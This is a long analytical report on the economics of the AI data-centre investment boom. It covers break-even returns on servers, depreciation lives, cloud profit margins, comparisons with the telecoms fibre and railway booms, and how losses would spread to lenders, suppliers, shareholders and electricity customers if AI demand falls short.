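Alphabet could cope with a delay like this. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, so a two-year delay would leave Alphabet about $33 billion short, and it had $242 billion of cash and securities in June. Oracle would cope much less well. Its contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, or an average of $60 billion a year, so the same delay could leave it as much as $120 billion short. Oracle has said it will limit itself to $20 billion of additional capital until 2030, a sixth of that shortfall.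 The early bills are probably smaller than average, which would reduce the gap, but Oracle would almost certainly have to borrow more or build less.

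## Will the investment pay for itself?

The money spent on data centres up to 2025 is probably earning a decent return. The $3.2 trillion the companies have promised but not yet spent will earn one only if AI revenue keeps growing very fast into the early 2030s.

### What a trillion dollars of servers has to earn

Servers wear out, so their owner needs to get back the purchase price as well as a return on it. The money for this comes from the cash margin, which is revenue minus the cost of electricity, staff, repairs and rent, before deducting anything for the servers themselves. If the margin is the same every year, the amount needed is:

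yearly cash margin = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here I is the investment, r is the yearly return that investors want and n is the number of years the servers earn money. The table works this out for $1 trillion of servers and a 10% return:

| Years of use | Cash margin needed each year | Depreciation each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $402bn | $333bn |
| 5 | $264bn | $200bn |
| 6 | $230bn | $167bn |

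Servers that last three years must earn 75% more each year than servers that last six. The required return matters less. Raising it to 12% increases the amount six-year servers must earn each year to only $243 billion.

The last column affects reported profit but not cash. If a company depreciates $1 trillion of servers over six years but they become worthless after three, it will have overstated its profit by about $167 billion in each of the first three years, and will then have to write off the remaining $500 billion.

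In practice the margin shrinks over time, because customers pay less for older chips. If it fell by 20% a year, the servers would have to earn $352 billion in their first year and would earn only $115 billion in their sixth. A delay at the start therefore costs more than it would if the margin stayed level.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in an April 2026 letter to shareholders that chips, servers and networking equipment have useful lives of five to six years, and data centres more than 30. Alphabet also uses about six years for servers.

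Companies used to depreciate their servers over shorter periods. Microsoft and Alphabet both went from four years to six in 2022 and 2023, and Oracle reached six in 2024. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In the same month Amazon, which buys the same chips, shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was speeding up the development of new equipment.

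Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the computing equipment's true useful life was two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Rental prices are a better test than accounting policies because they show what customers will pay for an old chip. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and around $2 to $3 in 2025. Amazon cut some of its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025. Prices fell much faster than 20% a year, which supports Burry's view that chips lose value quickly.

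A chip can lose most of its rental value and still be worth running. An Nvidia H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 21 cents an hour, around a tenth of an hourly rent of $2. In November 2025 CoreWeave's chief executive said that its A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Google said around the same time that it had seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, in full use.

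Three years therefore looks too short for a chip's useful life, and five or six looks reasonable. But all this evidence comes from years when computing capacity was scarce, and some of it comes from executives who had an interest in long lifetimes. In a glut, customers would move to newer chips first, and rents on the older ones could fall below the cost of running them.

A shortage of power can also shorten a chip's useful life. If a site has no spare electricity and new racks do 2.3 times as many calculations for the same power, the owner may replace chips that still work. That would be a good decision at the time, but the owner would have had fewer years to recover the cost of the old chips.

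### Cloud growth and margins

The best evidence for a return comes from the cloud businesses' results for the third quarter of 2026. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time. The profit figures are from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) and its report on Alphabet.

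| | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit | A year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0bn | 39% | $17.8bn | $11.4bn |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | $11.1bn | $3.6bn |
| Azure | $33.2bn | 48% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Operating profit also rose as a share of revenue, from 35% to about 39% at Amazon Web Services and from 24% to 36% at Google Cloud. Almost half of the two businesses' extra revenue became operating profit, even after depreciation on the new equipment.

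These results allow a rough test of whether the $410 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capex in 2025 will pay for itself. Jassy wrote in his letter that Amazon typically pays for equipment and buildings 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, so spending from 2025 should show up in revenue by late 2026. If 70% of the money went on servers that last six years and 30% on buildings that last 20, the investment must earn about $80 billion a year to return 10%.

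The combined operating profits of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were about $55 billion higher, at an annual rate, than in the same quarter of 2025. If Azure turned the same share of its new revenue into profit, it would add about $21 billion. Adding back perhaps $50 billion of depreciation on the new equipment brings the extra cash margin to around $125 billion a year. That is well above $80 billion and close to the $130 billion needed if the servers lasted only three years.

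The real return could be higher, because the $410 billion includes Meta's data centres and Amazon's warehouses, which earn nothing from cloud customers. It could also be lower, because Google Cloud's profit leaves out the cost of training at DeepMind, and some of the extra profit would have come from ordinary cloud growth without any AI. Some of Google's revenue also comes from selling TPU systems rather than from rent, and a customer that buys a system doesn't pay for it again the next quarter. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said growth was still very strong without them, but didn't give a figure.

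Microsoft's operating margin rose from 48.9% to 49.8%, but its gross profit grew by about 17% while revenue grew by 19% (金融界, *微软(MSFT.US)Q1营收同比增长19%至近923亿美元 Azure收入大增48%*, 2026). The cost of providing its services therefore grew faster than its sales, but savings elsewhere made up for it.

The investment has to earn more each year to pay for itself. On the same assumptions, the roughly $730 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 must earn another $143 billion a year, and $1 trillion in 2027 would have to earn a further $196 billion a year. The cloud businesses would have to add profit about twice as fast as they do now to earn the same return on the newest equipment.

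### Jassy's comparison with early AWS

Jassy thinks they can. In October he said that Amazon Web Services (AWS) should grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*). That would add about $74 billion to its revenue in 2027. If half of this became operating profit, Amazon would earn an extra $37 billion a year. Its $220 billion of capex in 2026 requires a cash margin of about $43 billion a year, which Amazon would probably reach once depreciation on the new equipment is added back. Jassy also expects AWS to pass $1 trillion of yearly sales within five to ten years, D'Innocenzio reports. That would take growth of about 18% a year over ten years, or 40% a year over five.

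In his April letter, Jassy compares the present with the first years of Amazon's cloud business. Three years after its launch, Amazon Web Services had revenue of $58 million a year. Three years into the AI boom, its AI revenue was running at over $15 billion a year, nearly 260 times as much. In the cloud business's early years, Amazon also had to spend heavily before customers paid, and Jassy writes that the company "liked the results".

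The comparison shows that Amazon has managed this kind of cash cycle before. It is less useful as a forecast. Early AWS was small enough for Amazon to survive a complete failure, and it had the market largely to itself for several years. Today Microsoft, Google, Oracle and many smaller firms are building the same thing at once. The 260-fold difference is also a poor measure of success, because Amazon is spending hundreds of times more as well. (Its capex for the whole company in 2009 was less than $400 million.)

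Jassy's more persuasive point is that customers had already committed to a "substantial portion" of the capacity Amazon would pay for in 2026. By October, he said, Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than 2 million a year, and customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

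These shortages are good evidence that the companies can rent out what they install this year and next. They are much weaker evidence about 2030. Far more capacity will be available by then, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for about two-fifths of the cloud companies' backlog, may have stopped growing.

### Advertising

AI can also pay for itself by improving advertising, but the results are less impressive. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second and 19% in the first, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Analysts had expected 15%. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was helping searches grow at their fastest rate in five years. But Rijo reports that paid clicks rose only 8% and the price per click 4%, so advertisers didn't pay much more for the extra searches.

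This may understate the return, because some of the spending protects revenue that Google already has. If Google hadn't added AI answers, more people might have taken their questions to ChatGPT. Nobody can measure the sales it would have lost.

Meta is the clearest test, since it has no large cloud business. In the second quarter its costs grew about twice as fast as its revenue, and its operating profit fell. Under the assumptions used for the cloud companies, its 2026 capex must earn about $28 billion a year. So far the gains from advertising haven't covered the growth in Meta's costs, which include research staff and products that may take years to earn anything.

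### Gartner's warning

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, warned on 14 October that the industry might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. The calculation covers all AI providers, not only the five companies in Bloomberg's count. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, gives the main figures:

| Gartner's estimate | Amount |
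| --- | --- |
| AI capital spending, 2025 to 2030 | $7.5tn |
| Revenue that data-centre owners need by the end of 2030 | $8.5tn |
| Revenue they can expect, at most | $3.6tn |
| Shortfall | $4.9tn |

The $8.5 trillion would cover announced capital spending and financing costs, and give the infrastructure's owners a 12% return. Gartner doesn't expect them to reach that return before the end of 2032. It assumes that they will receive no more than 30% of what people and businesses spend on AI, because companies that sell models, software and services keep the rest.

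Gartner's deadline is severe because Gartner counts the full cost of a server bought in 2030 but only its first few months of revenue, even though the server will earn most of its money after 2030. This affects a large part of the total spending, since Gartner expects nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

The formula for the yearly cash margin gives a fairer comparison. Suppose the $6 trillion is spent in steps of $1.2 trillion, $1.4 trillion, $1.6 trillion and $1.8 trillion, and every purchase starts to earn a year later and lasts six years. To be on course for a 12% return, the equipment must have earned about $3.5 trillion after running costs by the end of 2030. Gartner expects $3.6 trillion of revenue, so if running costs took a quarter of it, the owners would be about $800 billion short instead of $4.9 trillion.

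Gartner's revenue forecast, if right, still implies a poor return, though a much less disastrous one than the headline suggests. If servers last only three years, the amount needed by 2030 would rise to about $5.2 trillion, and the outlook would be nearly as bad as Gartner's.

Gartner's revenue forecast may be too low. Its maximum of $3.6 trillion over six years averages $600 billion a year. Amazon Web Services, Azure and Google Cloud already bring in revenue at a combined annual rate of about $440 billion. Much of that comes from ordinary cloud work that Gartner wouldn't count, but if AI causes most of their growth, the industry could pass Gartner's maximum before 2030.

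Companies would probably also cut their spending if revenue were lower than expected. Gartner's warning applies only if they keep spending at their current pace, and existing contracts cover less than half of the $7.5 trillion.

Gartner analyst Will Sommer said of the providers, "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). He means that each wants to sell the chips, the cloud, the models and the applications. The industry as a whole could earn an acceptable return while one or two of the five companies lose a lot of money.

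### Other break-even estimates

Earlier estimates asked how much revenue AI must bring in each year.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated in June 2024 that AI would have to bring in $600 billion a year in revenue to pay for the investment. He took Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips were about half the cost of running a data centre. He then doubled the result so that the companies renting the chips could make a 50% gross margin. Nvidia's sales have grown several times since then, so the same method would now give a much larger number.

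In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. Bain assumed capital spending of $500 billion a year and a healthy ratio of four dollars of revenue for each dollar of that spending. Four companies alone already spend well over $500 billion a year.

Two months later the bank JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on about $5 trillion of investment would require $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely. That looks too low, because the return alone would be $500 billion a year, leaving only $150 billion to run the data centres and replace their servers.

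The three estimates differ so much mainly because they are based on different assumptions about margins and how often the equipment needs replacing. In all three, AI revenue has to reach many hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That seemed absurd to many people in 2024, but it is much easier to imagine now that Anthropic alone has an annual revenue run rate of $68 billion.

### Falling prices

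Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This may be good news for data-centre owners, depending on why the cost falls and how customers respond, though it is often presented as bad news because customers will pay less and less for the same task.

Suppose a chip handles 1,000 tasks an hour at 0.3 cents each, earning $3 an hour. Better software then lets it handle 13,000 tasks an hour, and competition cuts the price of a task to one-thirteenth. The chip still earns $3 an hour if customers want 13 times as many tasks. If they want only six times as many, more than half of the chips will sit idle and chip rents will fall.

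Better software can therefore extend the life of an old chip, while better hardware shortens it, because a new chip that does the same task for a fraction of the cost lowers the rent of every older one. Epoch's figure includes both software and hardware improvements.

Amazon's figures suggest that demand has more than kept up so far. Bedrock, its service for running AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as a year earlier. Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies rose almost sevenfold, 华尔街见闻 reported in October. If both figures covered the same customers, the price per token would have fallen by about 60%. The customers differ somewhat, and a service growing from a small base can't show how the whole market will behave, but use is clearly very sensitive to price.

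Competition between models is harder on the companies that make them than on the cloud companies. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years. If he is right, a developer will find it hard to charge much more than its rivals, and free models that anyone can download will push prices down further. Amazon can rent out chips whichever model wins. But OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for their computing out of what they charge, so a price war could leave them unable to pay the cloud companies.

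### What customers get for their money

Businesses will keep paying for AI only if it saves or earns them more than it costs, and company accounts still show little evidence that it does. Fortune reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's own research had found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee.

The best early study, by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in 2025, followed 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on their pay or hours. Users saved about 3% of their time on average. The data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so the study is weak evidence of what customers gain today.

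Weak productivity figures don't mean that companies are wasting their money on AI. A company may use it to improve its service or keep up with competitors, and its customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. New technologies also tend to raise productivity only after businesses have reorganised around them. But that last argument can excuse almost any disappointing result, and it would be more convincing with an estimate of when the gains will appear.

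Spending by existing customers is better evidence. Kurian said that customers who were using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later. Companies rarely do that unless they find a product useful. Microsoft's Copilot had 30 million paid seats by the middle of 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, according to Herrera. At the original list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in at most $11 billion a year, about a third of what Microsoft must earn from its 2026 capex.

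### Telecoms fibre in the 1990s

After a 1996 law opened American telecoms to more competition, companies invested more than $500 billion in five years, mostly with borrowed money. They laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year, when it was roughly doubling every year. Meanwhile, new equipment allowed each fibre to carry far more data. When the boom ended, less than 5% of the fibre was in use, by common estimates.

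Prices collapsed, and many of the owners failed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

The closest similarity to the fibre boom is that better software and chips could reduce the need for data centres, just as better equipment reduced the need for fibre. The biggest difference is that most of the fibre was never switched on during the boom, whereas customers rent AI chips as soon as they are installed. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also make large profits from other businesses, which the fibre company Global Crossing did not.

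In one way, AI investors are worse off than fibre investors were, because their equipment loses its value faster. Fibre lasts for decades, so the cheap cables left over from the crash were still useful when video streaming arrived. Servers that stand idle from 2028 to 2034 will be worth almost nothing by the time demand catches up, although the buildings and grid connections will keep some of their value.

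### Railways in the nineteenth century

Britain's railway boom was larger relative to the economy than the AI boom is. In 1846 Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line, and by 1847 railway construction took up around 7% of national income. The $730 billion that four technology companies plan to spend in 2026 is a little over 2% of American GDP, and some of it will be spent abroad. British railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845 but had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. After a crash in the United States in 1893, courts controlled railways with about a quarter of the country's track.

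Railways were enormously useful, but many of the people who invested in them lost money because several companies had built lines to serve the same traffic. Even if AI transforms the economy, its investors could lose money too, because competition may pass most of the gains to users.

The comparison with railways fails because AI infrastructure needs replacing sooner and is easier for rivals to copy. A railway that survived its first bad decade often had the only line into a town and could earn money from it for a century. A cloud company must replace its servers about every six years, and its customers can switch to a competitor much more easily than a coal mine could switch railways.

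British investors in the 1840s also had something like purchase commitments. They could often buy a railway share for a deposit of about 10%, and they owed the rest whenever the company asked. Most of those demands came after the share price had started to fall, and many investors had to sell other shares to pay. About a third of the approved lines were never built, which spared their shareholders some of the cost. The technology companies are less free to abandon their plans, since perhaps two-thirds of their purchase commitments are firm.

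## Who else would lose if demand fell short?

Suppliers and landlords have borrowed money based on the five companies' promises, so a fall in demand for AI would also hurt those who lent them the money. That debt can build up before the five companies record any liability, according to the Morgan Stanley analysis reported by Axios.

Suppose a hyperscaler agrees to buy $10 billion of memory over five years and to rent a data centre that isn't built yet. The memory maker borrows $3 billion for a new factory, and the developer borrows $800 million for the building. Lenders have now provided $3.8 billion, but the hyperscaler's balance sheet hasn't changed. If the hyperscaler later needs less memory, the memory maker will still owe the $3 billion.

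The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, first examined this kind of borrowing in November 2026. It found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The $680 billion figure includes the big technology companies' own bonds. Private loans make the full total harder to measure.

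### Chip and memory makers

Memory makers have been hurt by falling demand before. When demand for computers and phones fell after the pandemic, Micron's revenue dropped from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and it lost $5.8 billion. A memory factory costs almost as much to own when it is half idle, so a fall in sales quickly turns into a loss. Micron has since announced plans to spend about $200 billion on American factories and research over many years.

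*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI has also raised the price of memory. If AI orders fell, factories could switch back to making ordinary memory, which would push its price down too. Memory makers would then earn less from all their customers.

The makers' main protection is the minimum quantities in their long-term supply agreements. An agreement whose price moves with the market protects a maker's sales volume but not its profit.

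Chip designers such as Nvidia carry another risk. Some guarantee that their chips will keep a certain value, which helps smaller companies borrow against the chips, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If second-hand prices collapsed, these designers would have to pay out just as sales of new chips were falling.

### Developers and neoclouds

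In late 2025, banks led by JPMorgan and Japan's MUFG arranged $38 billion of loans for two data center campuses that the developer Vantage is building in Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle is to rent them, mainly to supply OpenAI. Vantage can repay the banks as long as Oracle pays its rent, even if the buildings lose value in the meantime.

If the rent stopped, a developer would have little other money to draw on. In the earlier example of a $1 billion data centre built with an $800 million loan, a 20% fall in the building's value would wipe out the investors' $200 million, and a 40% fall would leave the bank $200 million short if it had to sell. Finding a new tenant might not solve the problem, because rent of $60 million a year instead of $100 million would barely cover the $56 million of interest.

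Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI computing capacity, are probably the most exposed group because they borrow heavily to buy chips and have no search engine or shopping site to cover their costs. Unsecured notes due in 2031 from CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

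That yield gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is:

yearly chance of default ≈ extra yield over safe debt ÷ share of the money lost in a default

If safe debt yields 5% and lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the extra 13% yield implies a default chance of 13% ÷ 60%, or about 22% a year. The true chance is probably lower, since investors also want a reward for taking the risk. Still, these prices are typical of a company that is in trouble or that investors fear soon will be.

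CoreWeave relies on contracts with stronger companies for protection. By late 2025, Meta had agreed to pay it up to $14.2 billion and OpenAI had agreed to pay it $22.4 billion. But the OpenAI contract would be worth much less if AI demand fell short, which is what CoreWeave's lenders fear.

### Lenders, insurers and pension funds

Private credit funds lend to companies without going through a bank or the bond market. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimated that private lenders had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. These companies paid about the same interest rates as other borrowers from private lenders. The BIS researchers concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risk, or the stock market might be too optimistic about AI.

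Lichtenberg reports that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and business development companies hold much of the riskier debt. Business development companies are investment funds that lend mostly to small and medium-sized firms, and many sell shares to the public. Some of these funds are already limiting how much money investors can take out, according to 第一财经, a Chinese financial news outlet that summarised the Fed's report. The limits keep a fund from having to sell loans quickly at low prices, but investors can't get their money when they want it.

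Insurers and pension funds often invest through asset managers. PIMCO, which manages money for both, bought about $18 billion of the bonds that financed Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's rent payments and guarantee protect the bondholders, so they should lose money only if Meta gets into serious financial trouble.

Pension funds also own data centres. In 2024 Canada's national pension fund, CPP Investments, took a 37.5% stake in a joint venture that planned to raise more than $15 billion, including debt, to build American data centres for hyperscalers. The fund manages over C$700 billion, so losing its whole investment would cost it only about 1% of its assets, but the same loss could badly hurt a small fund.

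The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private credit funds and utilities, by the Fed's count. Some of this is lending to companies as strong as Microsoft, so not all of it is risky. Faisal mentions reports that Citi and JPMorgan have been trying to sell some of their AI-related loans. Selling the loans makes the banks safer but transfers the risk to buyers who may be harder to identify.

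### Shareholders

Anyone with an ordinary American index fund has a large stake in AI. In 2025, Bank of England staff estimated in *All chips in!* that AI stocks made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500. On that basis, a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $44,000 in AI stocks. If those fell by 30% and nothing else moved, the saver would lose about $13,200.

Shareholders can lose money long before any company misses a payment. In one week of November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices then partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, so the fall is weak evidence about demand for AI, but it shows how much shareholders can lose within days.

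Shareholders have no contract to protect them, so they have to rely on diversification and time. Someone who retires in 2050 can wait for a recovery, but someone who needs the money next year may have to sell at a low price.

### Electricity customers

A utility that builds a power plant or power line for a data centre normally recovers the cost from its customers over several decades. If the data centre closes early or never opens, households and other businesses may have to pay the rest.

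Entergy, the local utility for Meta's Hyperion data center, is building three gas plants for it at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta's contract for the power lasts 15 years, but plants like these usually run for 30 years or more. If Meta didn't renew and no other large customer replaced it, Entergy's other customers could have to pay for the plants' remaining years. The plants would still work, though, and might be useful if demand for electricity had grown by then.

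Electricity customers can also pay for data centres that don't exist yet. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $23.1 billion to the cost of three auctions. If some of the expected data centres never open, customers will still have paid to reserve power for them.

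Some regulators now make data centres carry more of this risk. Since 2025, large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative. Rules differ by state, so some households are much better protected than others.

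### Slower orders, renegotiation and default

In the mildest scenario, the five companies keep using more computing but stop extending how far ahead they order. Suppose a company uses $10 billion of memory a year and, within one year, goes from having six months' supply on order to three years' supply. It orders $35 billion of memory that year: $10 billion to replace what it uses and $25 billion for the additional two and a half years' supply. The next year it orders only $10 billion, a fall of 71%, although it uses as much memory as before.

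Suppliers would keep delivering under their existing contracts, so few would miss a debt payment at first. Those that had expanded because they mistook the $35 billion for normal demand would suffer later, though their shareholders would probably lose money at once.

In a renegotiation, the buyer still intends to pay, but later or less than agreed. Suppose the hyperscaler in the first example persuades the memory maker to postpone the whole $10 billion order by two years. At 7%, the maker would owe its lenders $420 million in interest over that time. A large, profitable maker could manage that and might prefer it to losing the customer, but a neocloud with debts due next month might not survive the same delay.

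A default by a large AI customer would do the most damage. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe rent on the Vantage campuses, and Vantage would still owe the banks. The banks would lose money only if Oracle also failed to pay and Vantage couldn't find another tenant at a high enough rent. Each company in between can absorb some of the loss. But OpenAI has also signed large contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, so they would all have capacity to fill at the same time.

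### Official assessments

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have measured different parts of the risk:

| Assessment | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities of six companies | Just over $4tn |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Unstarted leases, contract commitments and guarantees of seven companies | Over $3tn |
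| BIS, January 2026 | Private credit loans to AI-related companies | Over $200bn |
| IMF, January 2026 | Effect of a moderate fall in AI shares, with tighter credit | Global growth 0.4 percentage points lower |

The first three results are amounts of money, not forecasts of losses. The Bank of England's $4 trillion is larger than Bloomberg's $3.2 trillion mainly because it includes debt and guarantees. It also adds SpaceX to Bloomberg's five companies. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) notes that the Bank's figure measures obligations that could create exposure. Only the IMF's figure comes from a scenario in which something goes wrong. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had started to model AI scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints.

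The Bank of England is most worried about how the financing ties companies and markets together. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread. Morningstar quotes the Bank's warning that in a severe shock, investors who had lost money on shares might sell other assets, including government bonds. A British pension saver could then lose money because of an American data centre that their fund had never invested in.

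There are good reasons to think the losses would be contained. The Fed's report described the banking system as sound and resilient, and the Bank of England said the same of the British financial system. In the hypothetical recession used for the Fed's 2025 stress test, share prices halved and unemployment reached 10%, yet all 22 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements, though the test preceded much of the recent borrowing. The Fed estimates that public debt tied to advanced computing is a little over $1.1 trillion, about a tenth of what Americans owed on their homes before the 2008 crisis.

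The big technology companies could also bear much of the loss themselves. They earn a great deal from other businesses, and their guarantees would pass weaker companies' losses to them. The Hong Kong news report *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* (信報財經新聞) says the Fed thinks this could limit the effect on the financial system. But the Fed adds that these companies may have far more to lose than their balance sheets show.

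Lenders' losses would also depend on the kind of asset securing their loans. A new owner could buy long-lived buildings, substations and power plants cheaply and use them when demand recovered, so lenders who financed them should get some of their money back. Lenders whose only security is ageing chips would have a much weaker claim.

The argument that losses would be contained is weakest where nobody can see who holds the debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell safe funds from dangerous ones tend to pull their money out of both. Hedge funds' borrowing is also at its highest since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013, so some might have to sell quickly.

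### The wider economy

The building boom has added surprisingly little to American output. The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect rises to about 0.6% when it includes the accompanying stock-market boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more.

Furman (2026) explains in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that 75% of the extra was imported. Buying a server made in Taiwan raises American investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to GDP.

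In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after. That would hurt, but it would be far from a recession. Exporting countries would suffer more. By his figures, the boom's extra imports are worth roughly $330 billion a year, and much of that money goes to Asian economies such as Taiwan and South Korea.

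Other estimates for the United States are worse. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, who had recently left as the IMF's second-in-command, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion and cut growth by about two percentage points, not counting any fall in investment. Her estimate probably differs from Furman's mostly because the two assume different falls in share prices, and Furman also assumes that the Fed responds to a weaker economy.

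Furman's result may also be too mild because his model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, whereas a bust can cause bankruptcies and frighten lenders into refusing good customers. He cautions that it is only one model. His result is more convincing as an estimate of the effects of slower orders than of a large default.

Some people would gain from a slowdown. Furman points out that the boom has raised interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Memory would get cheaper, and so might phones and laptops, since the New York Fed (2026) found that AI-driven costs were feeding into the prices of consumer electronics. A family buying a house and a computer in a mild AI slump could end up better off if its income didn't depend on building data centres.
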